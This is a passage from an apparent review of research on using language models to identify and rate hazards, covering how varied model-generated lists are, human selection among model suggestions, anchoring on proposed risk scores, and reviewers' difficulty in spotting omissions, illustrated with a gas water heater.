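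*Partnering with Generative AI* (Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel, 2026) compares the effects of having a model rewrite a person's idea, suggest alternatives or ask questions. In the first experiment, 486 people looked for new uses for car features such as cameras, sensors and speakers. Some began with an idea of their own, and GPT-4.1 then responded in one of these three ways. Others chatted freely with GPT-4.1 or worked without it. Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated the results.

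| What the model did | Quality | Diversity | Feeling of ownership (out of 7) | Mental workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Suggested alternatives | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Asked questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| Chatted freely | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
| Nothing (no model) | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |

Rewriting produced the best-rated but least varied ideas. Questions also improved quality and kept the ideas much more varied than rewriting did. Suggestions and free chat did not clearly improve quality.

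Maier and colleagues read 20 conversations from each arrangement to see what people had contributed. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the idea, 90% of people accepted the new version without developing it. When it made suggestions, 80% added little or nothing. When it asked questions, everyone developed the idea substantially, and 40% added something new. One person started with the idea of using car cameras for video calls. After GPT-4.1 mentioned that the cameras can work in low light and infrared, the idea became a system for detecting threats.

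In that example of the question arrangement, GPT-4.1 supplied both facts about car sensors and analogies from other fields before it asked anything, so the questions may not account for all of the difference in results.

A second experiment, in which 640 people invented products for British students, supports only part of the pattern. Questions and rewriting again improved quality, each by about half a standard deviation. Questions again led to more varied ideas than a single rewrite did (*d* = 0.39, on much the same scale as Hedges' *g*), but to less varied ideas than free chat did (*d* = −0.48). Suggestions, which had done poorly before, produced much more variety than a single rewrite (*d* = 1.04). The safest conclusion is that people who let a model rewrite their idea in one step tend to end up with ideas similar to everyone else's.

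Analysts who want a table tidied up may ask the model to make the wording more professional. "Tenants turn up the thermostat because the shower runs cold" could then come back as "user-induced temperature deviation", which leaves out why tenants do it. Asking the model to correct only spelling and layout keeps that reason in the table, where it can point to a remedy.

Questions from the model may be more useful in a hazard analysis than in these experiments, because an analyst who has visited the building has relevant information that isn't available to GPT-4.1, while a person inventing a use for a car camera does not. A question such as "Who resets the heater when it cuts out?" can bring up something that nobody thought to include in the system description. No one has tested whether such questions lead to more complete hazard lists.

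### Asking for criticism

The closest evidence on criticism comes from essay writing. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026), 247 people each wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one. Some had no help, some received short comments from one general assistant (either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2), and others received comments from both models, each assigned a different role. On the argumentative essay, for example, one model gave counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence.

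Comments from one assistant improved the essays by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and comments from two improved them by about a quarter of a point. One assistant also made different people's ideas slightly more alike, with an average similarity of 0.748, compared with 0.737 for two assistants and 0.735 without help. The difference between one and two assistants could be due to chance, so it is a weak reason to use two critics. The experiment also changed the models' roles along with their number, so either could be responsible. More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants.

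Giving a critic a specific task still seems sensible. "Check whether this list covers what happens during repairs" directs the model to a particular gap, while "What do you think of this list?" is likely to get general remarks. But criticism can't replace an independent list, because a model that has seen the analyst's entries may stay close to them, as GPT-4 often did in the trial with physicians.

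### Why separate sessions give similar lists

Asking the model again in a new session adds less variety than asking a second person, because each person knows a small and unusual part of what there is to know. A plumber and a fire investigator, for example, would probably start a list of water heater hazards with different items.

A language model learns from the writing of millions of people, but training combines it into a single set of probabilities for what text comes next. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which favours the kind of answer most raters like. Every new session draws on the same probabilities. In an article from Knowledge at Wharton, Meincke says the lack of distinct ideas is unsurprising because the ideas come from "the same underlying distribution".

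Repeated requests find rare hazards slowly. Suppose, for example, that a hazard has a 1% chance of appearing in any session. The chance of seeing it at least once in 20 sessions is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, and it takes 69 sessions to reach an even chance. A team of 20 people might do much better, because one of them may have seen such an accident happen and would mention it straight away.

Deng and colleagues compared 99 people with 99 separate GPT-4o sessions, each producing ten ideas for fitness products. They classified every idea by area of fitness, customer need and product form, using 28 categories in all. The first ideas from ten people, one each, covered an average of 14.3 categories, compared with 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions and 4.2 for ten sessions of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model. Ten ideas of exactly the same kind would cover 3 categories, one for each of the three classifications,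 so nearly all the GPT-5.6 Sol sessions began with the same sort of product.

After the first idea, GPT-4o was no more repetitive than a person, with both adding about one new category per idea out of a possible three. Deng and colleagues attribute the repetition to fixation, which occurs in a model because its earlier ideas are part of the input for each new one. One list from a model can therefore look as varied as one from a person, and an analyst who sees only that list can't tell that colleagues using the same model are getting much the same ideas.

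It is less clear that newer models are worse overall. Terwiesch and colleagues found that most later models produced more varied sets of 100 product ideas than the March 2023 version of GPT-4, although the newest model in their comparison of vendors was not the best. OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, came last because it kept suggesting desk organisers. These ideas came from long lists, so the results don't contradict the finding that GPT-5.6 Sol's sessions start in nearly the same place.

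### Getting a more varied list

Deng and colleagues tried to give each session a different starting point by assigning the model a persona. It played either a well-known fitness entrepreneur or an ordinary person chosen at random, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. They then counted the different combinations of area, need and form across the 99 sessions. GPT-4o produced 89 combinations without personas, 164 with the entrepreneurs and 208 with the ordinary people, the same number as 99 real people produced.

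With the ordinary personas, each session stayed closer to its own theme. To counter this, Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten short titles, revise them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then expand them into full ideas. Without personas, this raised the number of combinations in groups of 83 from 85 to 152. With ordinary personas, it reached 240, compared with 196 for people. Part of the gain may come from writing all ten ideas at once, since the improvement over personas alone was smaller when GPT-4o wrote them one at a time. People who followed a similar procedure did not produce more varied ideas, so the analyst should give this instruction to the model and not to colleagues.

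Terwiesch and colleagues tested a wider range of methods, using ideas for college students' products that would sell for under $50. Their diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity between ideas, so a higher score means more varied ideas. Everything from random personas down used GPT-4o, except the students' ideas and the pool from four companies.

| How the 100 ideas were produced | Diversity |
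|---|---|
| Students without a model | 0.773 |
| Pool of ideas from four companies' models | 0.763 |
| Random personas | 0.757 |
| A student's problem with the model's solution | 0.739 |
| Random design constraints, such as "must fold flat" | 0.735 |
| Short drafts, revised to differ, then expanded | 0.698 |
| A random Shakespeare sonnet in the request | 0.686 |
| Plain request for a list | 0.679 |
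| Existing ideas made "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| One idea from each fresh session | 0.452 |

The last row is the most useful for everyday work. An analyst who wants 30 hazards should ask for a list of 30, because 30 new sessions with one hazard each would mostly return the few most likely ones. Asking for bolder versions also backfired, because GPT-4o made products bolder in only a few ways, and many ended up with added scents.

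Pooling models from several companies worked well, but the best of the four scored 0.756 alone. The four averaged about 0.736, so the main benefit of pooling is that nobody has to know in advance which model is best. The sonnets show that random text does little unless it relates to the task. Stranger personas, even Martians, moved the ideas further from the students', but the models' ideas still clustered.

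*IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 prompts with five models on 81 design problems. Short instructions to go beyond the obvious produced more novel ideas than most prompts based on elaborate creativity methods. One effective approach was to have the model list ideas, sort them into categories, and then produce ideas outside those categories. But the five models' ideas were still similar to one another and relied heavily on digital technology, so combining ideas from several models can't fill a gap that all of them share.

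### From product ideas to hazards

Terwiesch and colleagues explain that a product team needs one excellent idea and can throw the bad ones away. By that standard, GPT-4 did extremely well. GPT-4 and students each wrote half of the 400 ideas tested, and 35 of the 40 that customers most wanted to buy were GPT-4's, even though its ideas were much more alike than the students'. But a hazard list that leaves out carbon monoxide is dangerous even if it has 35 excellent entries about the burner and the tank.

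The further a student's product idea was from anything GPT-4 had written, the less customers wanted to buy it. There is no reason to expect the same of hazards. A model may rarely mention a hazard because few people have written about it, and that doesn't make the hazard less harmful.

One of the product experiments measured something close to coverage. Terwiesch and colleagues calculated the distance from each of 200 student ideas to the nearest GPT-4o idea. The average distance was 0.546 with 100 GPT-4o ideas and 0.478 with 1,000, and it was still falling. They see this as a reason to generate ideas in bulk, since a model's ideas cost almost nothing. The result is much less encouraging for hazards, because ten times as many ideas reduced the average distance by only about 12%, and the distance for the hardest student idea to match by about 7%. Someone would also have to check the entries,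 which would take more than 16 hours for 1,000 hazards at one minute each.

The finding that separate sessions give similar results probably does apply to hazard identification, since it follows from how models work and not from the task. Repetition does little harm with well-known hazards, such as a blocked flue, which should be on every list. It matters more with unusual hazards, where a second analyst using the same model may add nothing.

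Personas should also work for hazard identification, because they broaden the search without requiring strange ideas. They would need to deal with the heater in different ways. A tenant notices cold showers, a gas fitter works on the burner with the cover off, and a cleaner may keep solvents in the same cupboard. Operating conditions, such as a power cut or a week when the flat is empty, can replace random design constraints.

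In product design, when the model revises its drafts to be bolder, the revised ideas replace the first ones. In a hazard analysis, this could replace "relief valve sticks shut" with something more exotic, so the analyst should keep the first list and ask the model for additions.

Novelty scores don't suit hazard identification, because a meteorite strike would score higher than a worn valve seal. The prompts that Carichon and colleagues found most effective used words such as "wild" and "absurd". Unlike a product idea, a proposed hazard can be false, because it may be physically impossible. None of these experiments tested whether more varied lists contained more such errors. Models already produced many invalid entries when they wrote HAZOP worksheets, so an analyst who asks for more variety should expect to spend more time checking.

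### Two requests for one water heater

The simplest request would be something like this:

> List the hazards of a domestic gas water heater with an electronic controller. For each one, give the cause, the consequence, and scores for severity and likelihood.

The model would probably return a long, orderly table listing scalds, a burst tank, carbon monoxide, gas leaks, and faults in sensors and valves. This is a good way to cover the ordinary hazards quickly. But most of the entries would fit any gas water heater, and a colleague who sent the same request would get a similar table. The analyst could also anchor on the scores, which are likely to be the weakest part of the answer.

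A request designed to widen the search would look quite different:

> These notes describe a gas water heater, the cupboard it stands in, and the people who live in the flat. Consider it first as a tenant, then as a gas fitter, then as a cleaner. For each person, name five situations that could lead to harm, in a few words each. If two are similar, keep both and add a different one. Then ask me questions about this building that would show which situations could happen here. Do not write finished hazards or give scores.

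This request should produce about 15 short situations and a set of questions. The questions might include whether anyone stores paint in the cupboard, or whether anyone has fitted a stronger kitchen fan since the last flue test. A powerful fan can draw burnt gas back into the room. The analyst would then have to find the answers and write the hazards, which takes much longer than reading a table. Some questions would reveal no hazard, and the model's output could easily leave out a temperature sensor that slowly loses accuracy, since a tenant or a cleaner would not think of it.

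The first request therefore suits the standard parts of the heater, and the second suits the building and the people in it. The analyst should send the two requests in separate sessions, because a model that has just written a table of valve and sensor faults is likely to keep listing more of them.

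## Choosing among the model's proposals and rating them

A model can return far more hazards than anyone wants to read. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used GPT-4o to work through STPA for a simple app that recommends hiking trails. They started with 20 groups with a stake in the app, such as hikers and local businesses, which led to 145 possible losses and then to 1,159 hazards. Analysing the losses with GPT-4o took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. A person who spent one minute on each hazard would need more than 19 hours.

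After the model lists possible hazards, a person has to decide which entries to keep, reword, merge or throw out, and how serious each one is. Several tools divide the work this way. This keeps a person responsible for the result, but someone who only chooses from the list can't add hazards the model missed.

In tests of such tools, users finished with more entries, or with entries that experts rated higher. There is much less evidence that people choose well among a model's proposals. Proposed risk scores need more caution than proposed hazards, because an analyst who has seen a score may find it hard to ignore.

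### From uses to people to harms

The best-tested tools of this kind are for people who build AI products. These tools cover harms such as unfair treatment and loss of privacy as well as injury, but the task is similar because users have to list what could go wrong before the product exists.

*FARSIGHT* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool for people who write the instructions that turn a language model into an app. Farsight builds on AHA!, a 2023 tool by Buçinca and colleagues in which a model writes examples of the harm an AI system could do. The user first corrects a short summary of the app. Clicking on the summary shows ways people might use the app, clicking on a use shows the people it would affect, and clicking on a person shows possible harms. These entries form a tree that the user can edit at any point, and the model can redo everything below a changed entry.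 Some boxes contain only a hint, such as "increased labor?", to encourage users to write harms of their own.

For an app that detects abusive text, one branch ran from personnel departments screening job applicants to applicants whom the app might unfairly reject. For the water heater, a branch might run from a tenant drying laundry in the heater cupboard, to a child asleep in the next room, to carbon monoxide poisoning because the laundry covered the air vent. Adding one missing use gives the analyst a new branch of harms to examine, but if neither the analyst nor the model thinks of the laundry, the analysis misses that entire branch.

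Wang and colleagues tested Farsight with 42 people at Google. Some used the full tool, and some used Farsight Lite, which listed uses and harms in a sidebar but had no tree. Some used a written guide that combined Microsoft's questions for anticipating harm with a list of 20 kinds of harm. The 28 people who used both the guide and one version of Farsight listed about four more harms with Farsight. Raters did not find these harms more likely or severe than those listed with the guide.

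Farsight users may have listed more harms partly because each entry took less effort. They could export the model's harms with one click and keep those they agreed with and would report to colleagues, whereas people with the guide had to think of every harm themselves. The Farsight count therefore includes both harms that people thought of and harms they only approved, as did the count in the construction trial.

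A second comparison avoids this problem. Before using any tool, everyone had ten minutes to list harms from an app that shortens emails. Afterwards, they had ten minutes to do the same for an app that summarises articles, again without help.

| Tool used in between (14 people each) | Average change in harms listed unaided |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

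This is the opposite of narrowing in later work, and copying can't explain it. People also changed their approach. At first, most of them started from ways the app could fail, such as a wrong summary, much as an FMEA does. Later, more of them started from who would use the app and why. Those who had used the full version also thought more about people who never use the app, and about harms that lead to other harms. Farsight Lite increased the count at least as much, so people may not need to edit a tree to learn from the examples.

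The result differs from that of the brainstorming experiment by Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, in which people who had seen a model's strategies were later less original. The difference may be because Farsight's users had up to 25 minutes with worked examples, while the brainstormers had two minutes per object. But the unaided test came straight after the tool, and the two apps were very similar. Wang and colleagues suggest that some people may also have listed fewer harms after using the guide because it had tired them. Nobody knows whether the gain would last a month or carry over to a different kind of app.

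The finding that the extra harms were no more severe is also weak, because the raters barely agreed. Seven people with experience of assessing AI harms rated 989 entries, with three raters for each. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, three raters scored the likelihood of a wrong summary damaging journalists' reputations as 1, 4 and 3 on a four-point scale. With ratings this inconsistent, the study could easily have missed a real difference between the tools.

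### How people used the suggestions

Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRIVY*, adapted Farsight's approach to privacy. They recruited 24 people who design or develop AI products but are not privacy experts. Each assessed either an assistant that summarises online meetings or a social media feature that lets users describe in words who should see a post. Half of the participants used a version of Privy with GPT-4.1, and the other half filled in a template. Both groups had the same steps and the same list of 12 kinds of privacy risk, but GPT-4.1 could also write an example of each kind for the product. Everyone had 25 minutes to choose and describe the three risks they thought most important to address.

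Some participants put GPT-4.1's examples into the report unchanged. Others built on them, including one who explained that a suggested risk could arise if the assistant took a screenshot and stored it on an unprotected server. One participant came up with a new misuse after reading the suggested uses.

A few people tried to protect their own judgement. One wrote down ideas before looking at the model's prompts, to avoid bias. Another checked that the report still included the risks they had thought most important before seeing the suggestions. Lee and colleagues do not report how many people worked in each way, so it isn't clear whether these careful users were typical or whether their reports were better.

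The participant who wrote ideas down first also said the examples were useful because they included risks, such as surveillance, that were easy to recognise but would not have come to mind unprompted. Similarly, an analyst who has forgotten about scale in the relief valve will probably recognise the problem if a model lists it, but this doesn't help with hazards that the model leaves out.

Another participant worried that less experienced colleagues would glance at a suggestion, decide that it looked good and accept it. The same person found it hard to keep 7 to 12 suggestions in mind at once. Over-reliance could develop this way in a hazard analysis without anyone being especially careless, because reviewers give the fortieth entry less thought than the fourth, and accepting an entry takes less effort than checking whether it applies to this heater.

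As a safeguard against this, Privy requires users to judge the relevance and severity of a suggestion themselves before including it. Similar forcing steps in the experiment with photographs of meals helped only partly. Lee and colleagues did not compare Privy with a version that lacked the safeguard, so the safeguard's effect is unknown.

### What the graders could not see

Thirteen privacy experts graded the reports without knowing which version of Privy had produced them. On a six-point scale, the risks from the GPT-4.1 version averaged 5.09 for relevance and 5.46 for severity, compared with 4.06 and 4.49 for those from the template. The risks from the GPT-4.1 version also scored higher for clarity and for matching the kind of risk the user had named. Lee and colleagues adjusted for some graders being stricter than others and found that all of these differences were unlikely to be due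 to chance.

The users did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the two versions almost the same for usability, 76.0 and 75.6 out of 100, and found them about equally useful. A company that only asked its analysts whether they liked a tool could therefore miss a large change in the quality of their work.

The grades are good evidence that GPT-4.1 improved the entries, but they don't show how. People may have chosen more important risks, or they may have described similar risks better. For example, "Someone could see the recording" sounds less severe than a full account of a manager using it to decide whom to fire, even though both describe the same risk.

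The grades also can't show that people considered a wide range of risks, because the graders scored what was in each report and not what was missing. Lee and colleagues also asked each expert to name the three kinds of risk most crucial for the product, which allows a rough check. The table shows some of the largest mismatches. Exclusion means failing to give people notice of, and control over, how a product uses their data. Aggregation means combining pieces of data to work out something new about a person.

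| Product and kind of risk | Times listed with GPT-4.1 (6 reports) | Times listed with template (6 reports) | Times chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting assistant: surveillance | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Meeting assistant: exclusion | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Audience feature: surveillance | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Audience feature: aggregation | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Seven experts assessed the meeting assistant and six assessed the audience feature. Experts chose aggregation most often for the audience feature, but nobody using GPT-4.1 listed it. The tool could produce an example of every kind of risk, so people probably left aggregation out when choosing among the examples. The people using the template all omitted exclusion for the meeting assistant.

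Neither version consistently led to a wider range of risks. For the meeting assistant, the six GPT-4.1 reports covered nine kinds of risk and the six template reports covered eight. For the audience feature, they covered seven and ten. With so few reports, these differences could easily be chance. The limit of three risks per report also forced everyone to leave something out, which a hazard table would not do. Still, the group that covered only seven kinds used the version with the better grades, so individual entries can be graded highly even when together they cover a narrow range of risks.

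Grading only the finished lists can reward the wrong choice. In an invented example, a model proposes 30 hazards for the water heater, of which 20 are real. One analyst keeps all 20 real hazards and 8 false ones, while a second keeps 17 real hazards and 1 false one. A grader who sees only the finished lists will probably prefer the second, because about 94% of its hazards are real, compared with 71% of the first. But the second analyst has discarded three real hazards, which might include carbon monoxide.

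### Do people choose well?

Two experiments on choosing come from creative work, where people want the best few ideas, while an analyst has to keep every real hazard.

*Beyond Fluency*, an unpublished working paper by Salas and Hosanagar, is the original account of an experiment based on the New Yorker's cartoon caption contest. According to *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, an article Hosanagar co-wrote for MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, people had AI help with producing captions, selecting them, both or neither. Help with producing captions made them less varied, while help with selecting left them about as varied as captions from people working without AI. Average quality rose most when people had help with both. The article doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the effects, so the results indicate only the direction of the effects.

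A tool that proposes hazards for an analyst to choose from is most like the group that had help only with producing captions, where people's own choices did not restore the lost variety. This result does not necessarily favour the reverse arrangement, in which the analyst writes the hazards and the model helps to choose among them, because a varied list can still miss important hazards. For example, a model could wrongly remove the only entry about burnt gas and leave a list that is still varied. Since models have often rated risks badly, it is safer to let them point out possible duplicates than to let them delete anything.

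People may make their worst choices when they can only approve what a tool proposes. Hosanagar and Ahn (2024), in *Designing Human and Generative AI Collaboration*, found that stories were less interesting and of lower quality when people could only confirm the AI's output. These stories were also the most alike, according to the article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Stories were considerably more varied when people came up with the ideas and AI wrote the draft. A hazard tool with only "accept" and "reject" buttons would put the analyst in the confirm-only position.

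Farsight also lets people add their own entries. One participant saw two suggested uses of the app that detects abusive text, one by online moderators and the other by hate groups looking for recruits. They combined these into a new harm, death threats against moderators from groups that felt censored. Such connections are valuable because they are easy to miss when each entry has its own row.

Whether a strange suggestion is kept can depend on who reviews it. For an app that answers maths questions, Farsight sometimes suggested that fraudsters might use it to explain complicated investment schemes to their victims. Some participants thought this was relevant and others thought it was unrealistic. Similarly, an analyst who has only seen tidy heater cupboards might strike out "tenant stores paint thinner beside the burner".

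A strict rule for rejection would make the list depend less on who reviews it. The analyst could remove an entry only if it is physically impossible, duplicates another entry or concerns a different system. Being unlikely would not be grounds for removal, because the team rates likelihood later in a separate column. The drawback is that someone would have to rate a longer list with more weak entries.

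Merging entries shortens the list but can hide a hazard almost as well as deleting it. Hong and colleagues supervised GPT-4o as it merged similar hazards, reducing the 1,159 to 50, an average of about 23 per final entry. One of the 50 is that the app recommends trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". This combines damage to plants and wildlife with the danger to a hiker caught in a storm. No single severity score suits both, and closing a trail to protect nesting birds does not protect a hiker from a storm.

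Hong and colleagues designed safeguards for three of the 50 hazards as an illustration: poor personalisation, a lack of monitoring, and no way for users to withdraw consent. A real team that stopped there would have left the hiker unprotected. Hong and colleagues warn that developers might rely too much on the model, and that those without safety training might produce a more superficial analysis. One precaution is to merge two hazards only when they have the same cause, could hurt the same people and need the same remedy, and to keep the original entries under the merged one.

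### What rating tools show the engineer

Once the list of hazards is settled, the analyst has to rate each one. Two institutes of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, have built tools in which a model also proposes the ratings.

Fraunhofer IESE's *Unlocking Automotive Safety* describes LASAR, a tool for automotive hazard analysis. A model first sorts a catalogue of driving situations into relevant and irrelevant ones, and the engineer checks the result. For a hazard in a given situation, the tool then proposes values for severity, exposure and controllability, the three ratings in the road vehicle standard, and gives reasons and real-world examples. The engineer can review, change or approve the values, and the tool enters the result in the hazard table.

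The first step needs particular care. If the model labels a situation irrelevant and the engineer accepts the label, nobody will rate the hazards that occur in that situation. A wrong severity score at least stays in the table, where a colleague might question it.

Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes AS-PHALT, which is meant for uses such as heavy machinery and robots that share a workspace with people. It has three phases:

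- The engineer describes the system briefly. The model turns the description into requirements, which are statements of what the system should do, and the engineer corrects them.
- The model proposes hazards from the corrected description, using standard categories. The engineer removes duplicates and marks irrelevant entries.
- The model proposes values for severity, frequency of exposure, probability, and how easily a person could avoid the harm. The tool uses them to calculate a safety integrity level, which determines how dependable the safeguards must be.

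Working in phases lets the engineer catch a mistake before it affects later phases. But narrowing can begin in the first phase, before anyone has listed a hazard. For the water heater, the model might write that the system should heat water to the set point and close the gas valve when the water is hot. If no requirement mentions fresh air for the burner, the hazards proposed in the second phase may not cover it either. The engineer should therefore check the requirements for gaps as carefully as the hazards.

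In both tools, the model's ratings are on the screen when the engineer starts to consider the risk. LASAR's reasons may or may not make this safer. *Towards LLM-augmented Situation Space Analysis for the Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Hillen, Helten and Reich, 2024), the paper behind LASAR, reports that engineers in its case study benefited from the proposed ratings and the reasoning. Fraunhofer IESE adds that the reasons and examples made engineers more confident in the quality of the analysis. But the engineers could have become more confident without becoming more accurate. The management consultants who used GPT-4 wrote more persuasive recommendations even when they had chosen the wrong brand.

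A reason for a rating is most useful when it contains a fact that the engineer can check. For example, the engineer can compare "The vehicle ahead is 33 metres away" with the description of the situation. "A typical driver would react in time" sounds just as sensible, but it mostly restates the rating. An engineer who finds such a sentence convincing may become more attached to a wrong rating than if the tool had given no reason.

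### One hazard, rated both ways

The wheel-of-fortune experiment gives a rough idea of how far a number can shift a person's judgement. The wheel's two numbers were 55 points apart, and the median estimates differed by 20 points, or about 36% of that gap. A model's score might shift an analyst's rating more because it looks informed, or less because the analyst knows the building. The 36% is only a placeholder until someone measures the effect on hazard ratings.

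The scores and facts in this example are invented. The hazard is that a kitchen fan draws burnt gas back down the heater's flue and into the flat. The analyst rates severity and likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. If the score is 16 or more, the heater must stay off until someone has dealt with the problem. If it is lower, a technician looks at the problem during the next yearly service.

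According to the analyst's notes, the tenants fitted a stronger fan last winter and run it every evening with the windows shut, and nobody has tested the flue since. The model proposes a severity of 5 and a likelihood of 2, on the grounds that flues are designed to carry gas outdoors and regular testing makes failures rare.

An analyst who sees this first finds the likelihood of 2 a little low, remembers the fan, and raises it to 3, which feels like a proper correction. The risk score is then 15, so the heater stays on.

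If the analyst rates the hazard before seeing the model's rating, they consider only how likely it is in this flat and, from the notes, give it a 4. They then see that the model gave it a 2, a gap large enough to need explaining. The model's reason depends on regular testing, which has not happened here. The analyst keeps the rating at 4, and the heater is switched off until a technician has tested the flue with the fan running.

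| | Model's score seen first | Analyst's score written first |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 5 | 5 |
| Model's likelihood | 2 | 2 |
| Analyst's final likelihood | 3 | 4 |
| Risk score | 15 | 20 |
| Result | Check at the next service | Heater off until tested |

If the model proposes a likelihood of 2, a pull of 36% would lower an analyst's rating from 4 to about 3.3, which the analyst would round to 3. Even a modest pull can change the decision when a score is close to a threshold.

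The model's score can also correct the analyst. Suppose the analyst had been thinking of headaches and given the hazard a severity of 3. The model's 5 would remind the analyst that carbon monoxide kills people in their sleep. An analyst who rates first can still benefit from this correction, and can use the size of the disagreement to decide which ratings to re-examine.

### When a proposed score helps

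If the model is accurate enough, seeing its score first can make the analyst more accurate too, because the analyst's rating is pulled towards the model's. A simple calculation shows how accurate the model has to be.

Suppose that *n* analysts rate a hazard on a ten-point scale. Working alone, they are right on average, but their individual ratings vary around the right value with a standard deviation of *σ*. The model's score is wrong by *m* points, and seeing it moves each analyst a fraction *w* of the way towards it. The expected squared error of the team's average is then

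(1 − *w*)²*σ*²/*n* + *w*²*m*²

The first term is the analysts' own inconsistency, which shrinks as the team grows. The second is the error they adopt from the model, which stays the same however many analysts there are because they have all seen the same number.

If four analysts' scores have a standard deviation of 2 and they see no model score, the expected squared error of their average is 1. If they see a model score that is four points out and move 36% of the way towards it, the error rises to about 2.5. If the model's score is exactly right, the error falls to about 0.4. In this example, the analysts should see the model's score before giving their own only if they expect it to be within about two points of the right answer. With more analysts, the model has to be more accurate. The tests of models' own ratings give little reason to expect such accuracy on an unfamiliar system.

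Anchoring also makes a team look more certain than it should. In the same example, the standard deviation of the analysts' ratings falls from 2 to about 1.3, whether the model is right or wrong. A manager who sees four similar scores may mistake them for four independent opinions.

The calculation assumes that the analysts are right on average when they work alone, which is optimistic because people share mistakes too. The raters in the Farsight study also agreed so little that a single person's first score may not be very reliable. Their disagreement is a good reason to have several people rate the most serious hazards separately. Showing them all the same number beforehand would make them agree more, but not necessarily make them more accurate.

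Rating hazards before seeing the model's scores takes little time compared with listing hazards before seeing the model's list. The analyst has to read each hazard anyway, and writing down two numbers adds only a few seconds. If the model has already filled in a table, a colleague can hide the score columns before the analyst opens it.

The harder part is getting people to take the model's score seriously once they have written their own. The radiologists who answered first rarely changed their answers after seeing the AI system's. To prevent this, a team could require a short written explanation whenever the two scores differ by two points or more, or put the hazard in different risk classes. For the kitchen fan, someone would write one line explaining that nobody has tested the flue since the tenants fitted the new fan.

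## Looking for hazards that nobody listed

A hazard missing from the hazard table gets no rating, however carefully an analyst rates the others. Many organisations rely on a review to catch such gaps, but the reviewer considers only whether each listed hazard is real and whether its score makes sense.

AI-drafted legal documents raise the same problem. Williams (2026) explains in *From Process to Evidence* that a lawyer can check a suspicious citation against a database, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research the tool was supposed to do.

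*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a reviewer who always knows whether a proposed hazard is real can't tell from those verdicts whether a list is complete. Such a reviewer can remove every false entry by checking the rows one at a time. But if two heaters have identical hazard lists, and one heater has a further hazard that nobody wrote down, the verdicts on the rows will be the same for both. The reviewer might still think of the extra hazard, but that means doing hazard identification again.

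Repeated reviews can make a hazard list more accurate without making it more complete. If a list contains 20 real hazards and 10 false ones but misses 6 others, three rounds of deleting false entries might remove all 10 without adding any of the 6 missing hazards. The corrected list would also look more trustworthy.

### How often reviewers notice an omission

The most useful figures on human reviewers come from medicine. In a 2025 experiment, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and roughly the same share of the objective errors.

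It is a little surprising that the omissions were no harder to catch. *For the record*, a review of research on AI-drafted clinical notes, warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent. Perhaps physicians know so well what a message to a patient should contain that they notice when something is missing. A reviewer of an unfamiliar system knows less about what should be there.

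More worryingly, the physicians missed most errors of both kinds. If each reviewer independently catches a third of the omissions, three reviewers together will still miss (2/3)³, or about 30%, of them. They will miss more if they tend to overlook the same ones.

Language models are much worse at spotting omissions than other errors. Fox and colleagues started with consultation transcripts and accurate clinical notes. They removed one fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, which gave 293 notes with an omission and 202 with a wrong statement. A GPT model then judged each note against its transcript, using eight different sets of instructions.

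One measure was how often the model scored the flawed note worse than the intact one, which would happen 50% of the time by guessing. The eight versions achieved 79% to 94% for wrong statements and 50% to 63% for omissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested with two of the eight, achieved 95% and 96% for wrong statements, and 55% and 68% for omissions.

A real reviewer has only one version of the note, which makes the task harder. When the GPT model was asked for a yes-or-no verdict that explicitly covered completeness, it flagged about 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the notes with nothing missing. If half of all notes lack something important, a note that this model passes still has a 46% chance of missing something, so its approval is very weak evidence that the note is complete.

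Chen and colleagues found the same weakness with lists, which are more like a hazard table. They tested Qwen2.5 models on 240 sets of words with a shared meaning, taken from the lexical database WordNet. Each set appeared in three versions: intact, with two wrong words added, and with two correct words removed. The models then named words to remove or add.

| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Words wrongly added to each intact list |
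|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model restored more of the missing words mainly because it added so many words to every list. A model that reviewed hazard lists this way would find some omissions, but the analyst would have to pick them out of a much longer list of false or duplicate hazards.

GPT-5.1, a later and stronger model, had the same problem even on an easier task. It was given 15 words, a simple rule such as "contains a double letter", and a list meant to contain every word that fitted the rule. It caught 64% of the omissions, but added words to 54% of the lists that were already complete. The gap between those two figures could be due to chance. For wrong entries, the corresponding figures were 94% and 64%, a clear difference.

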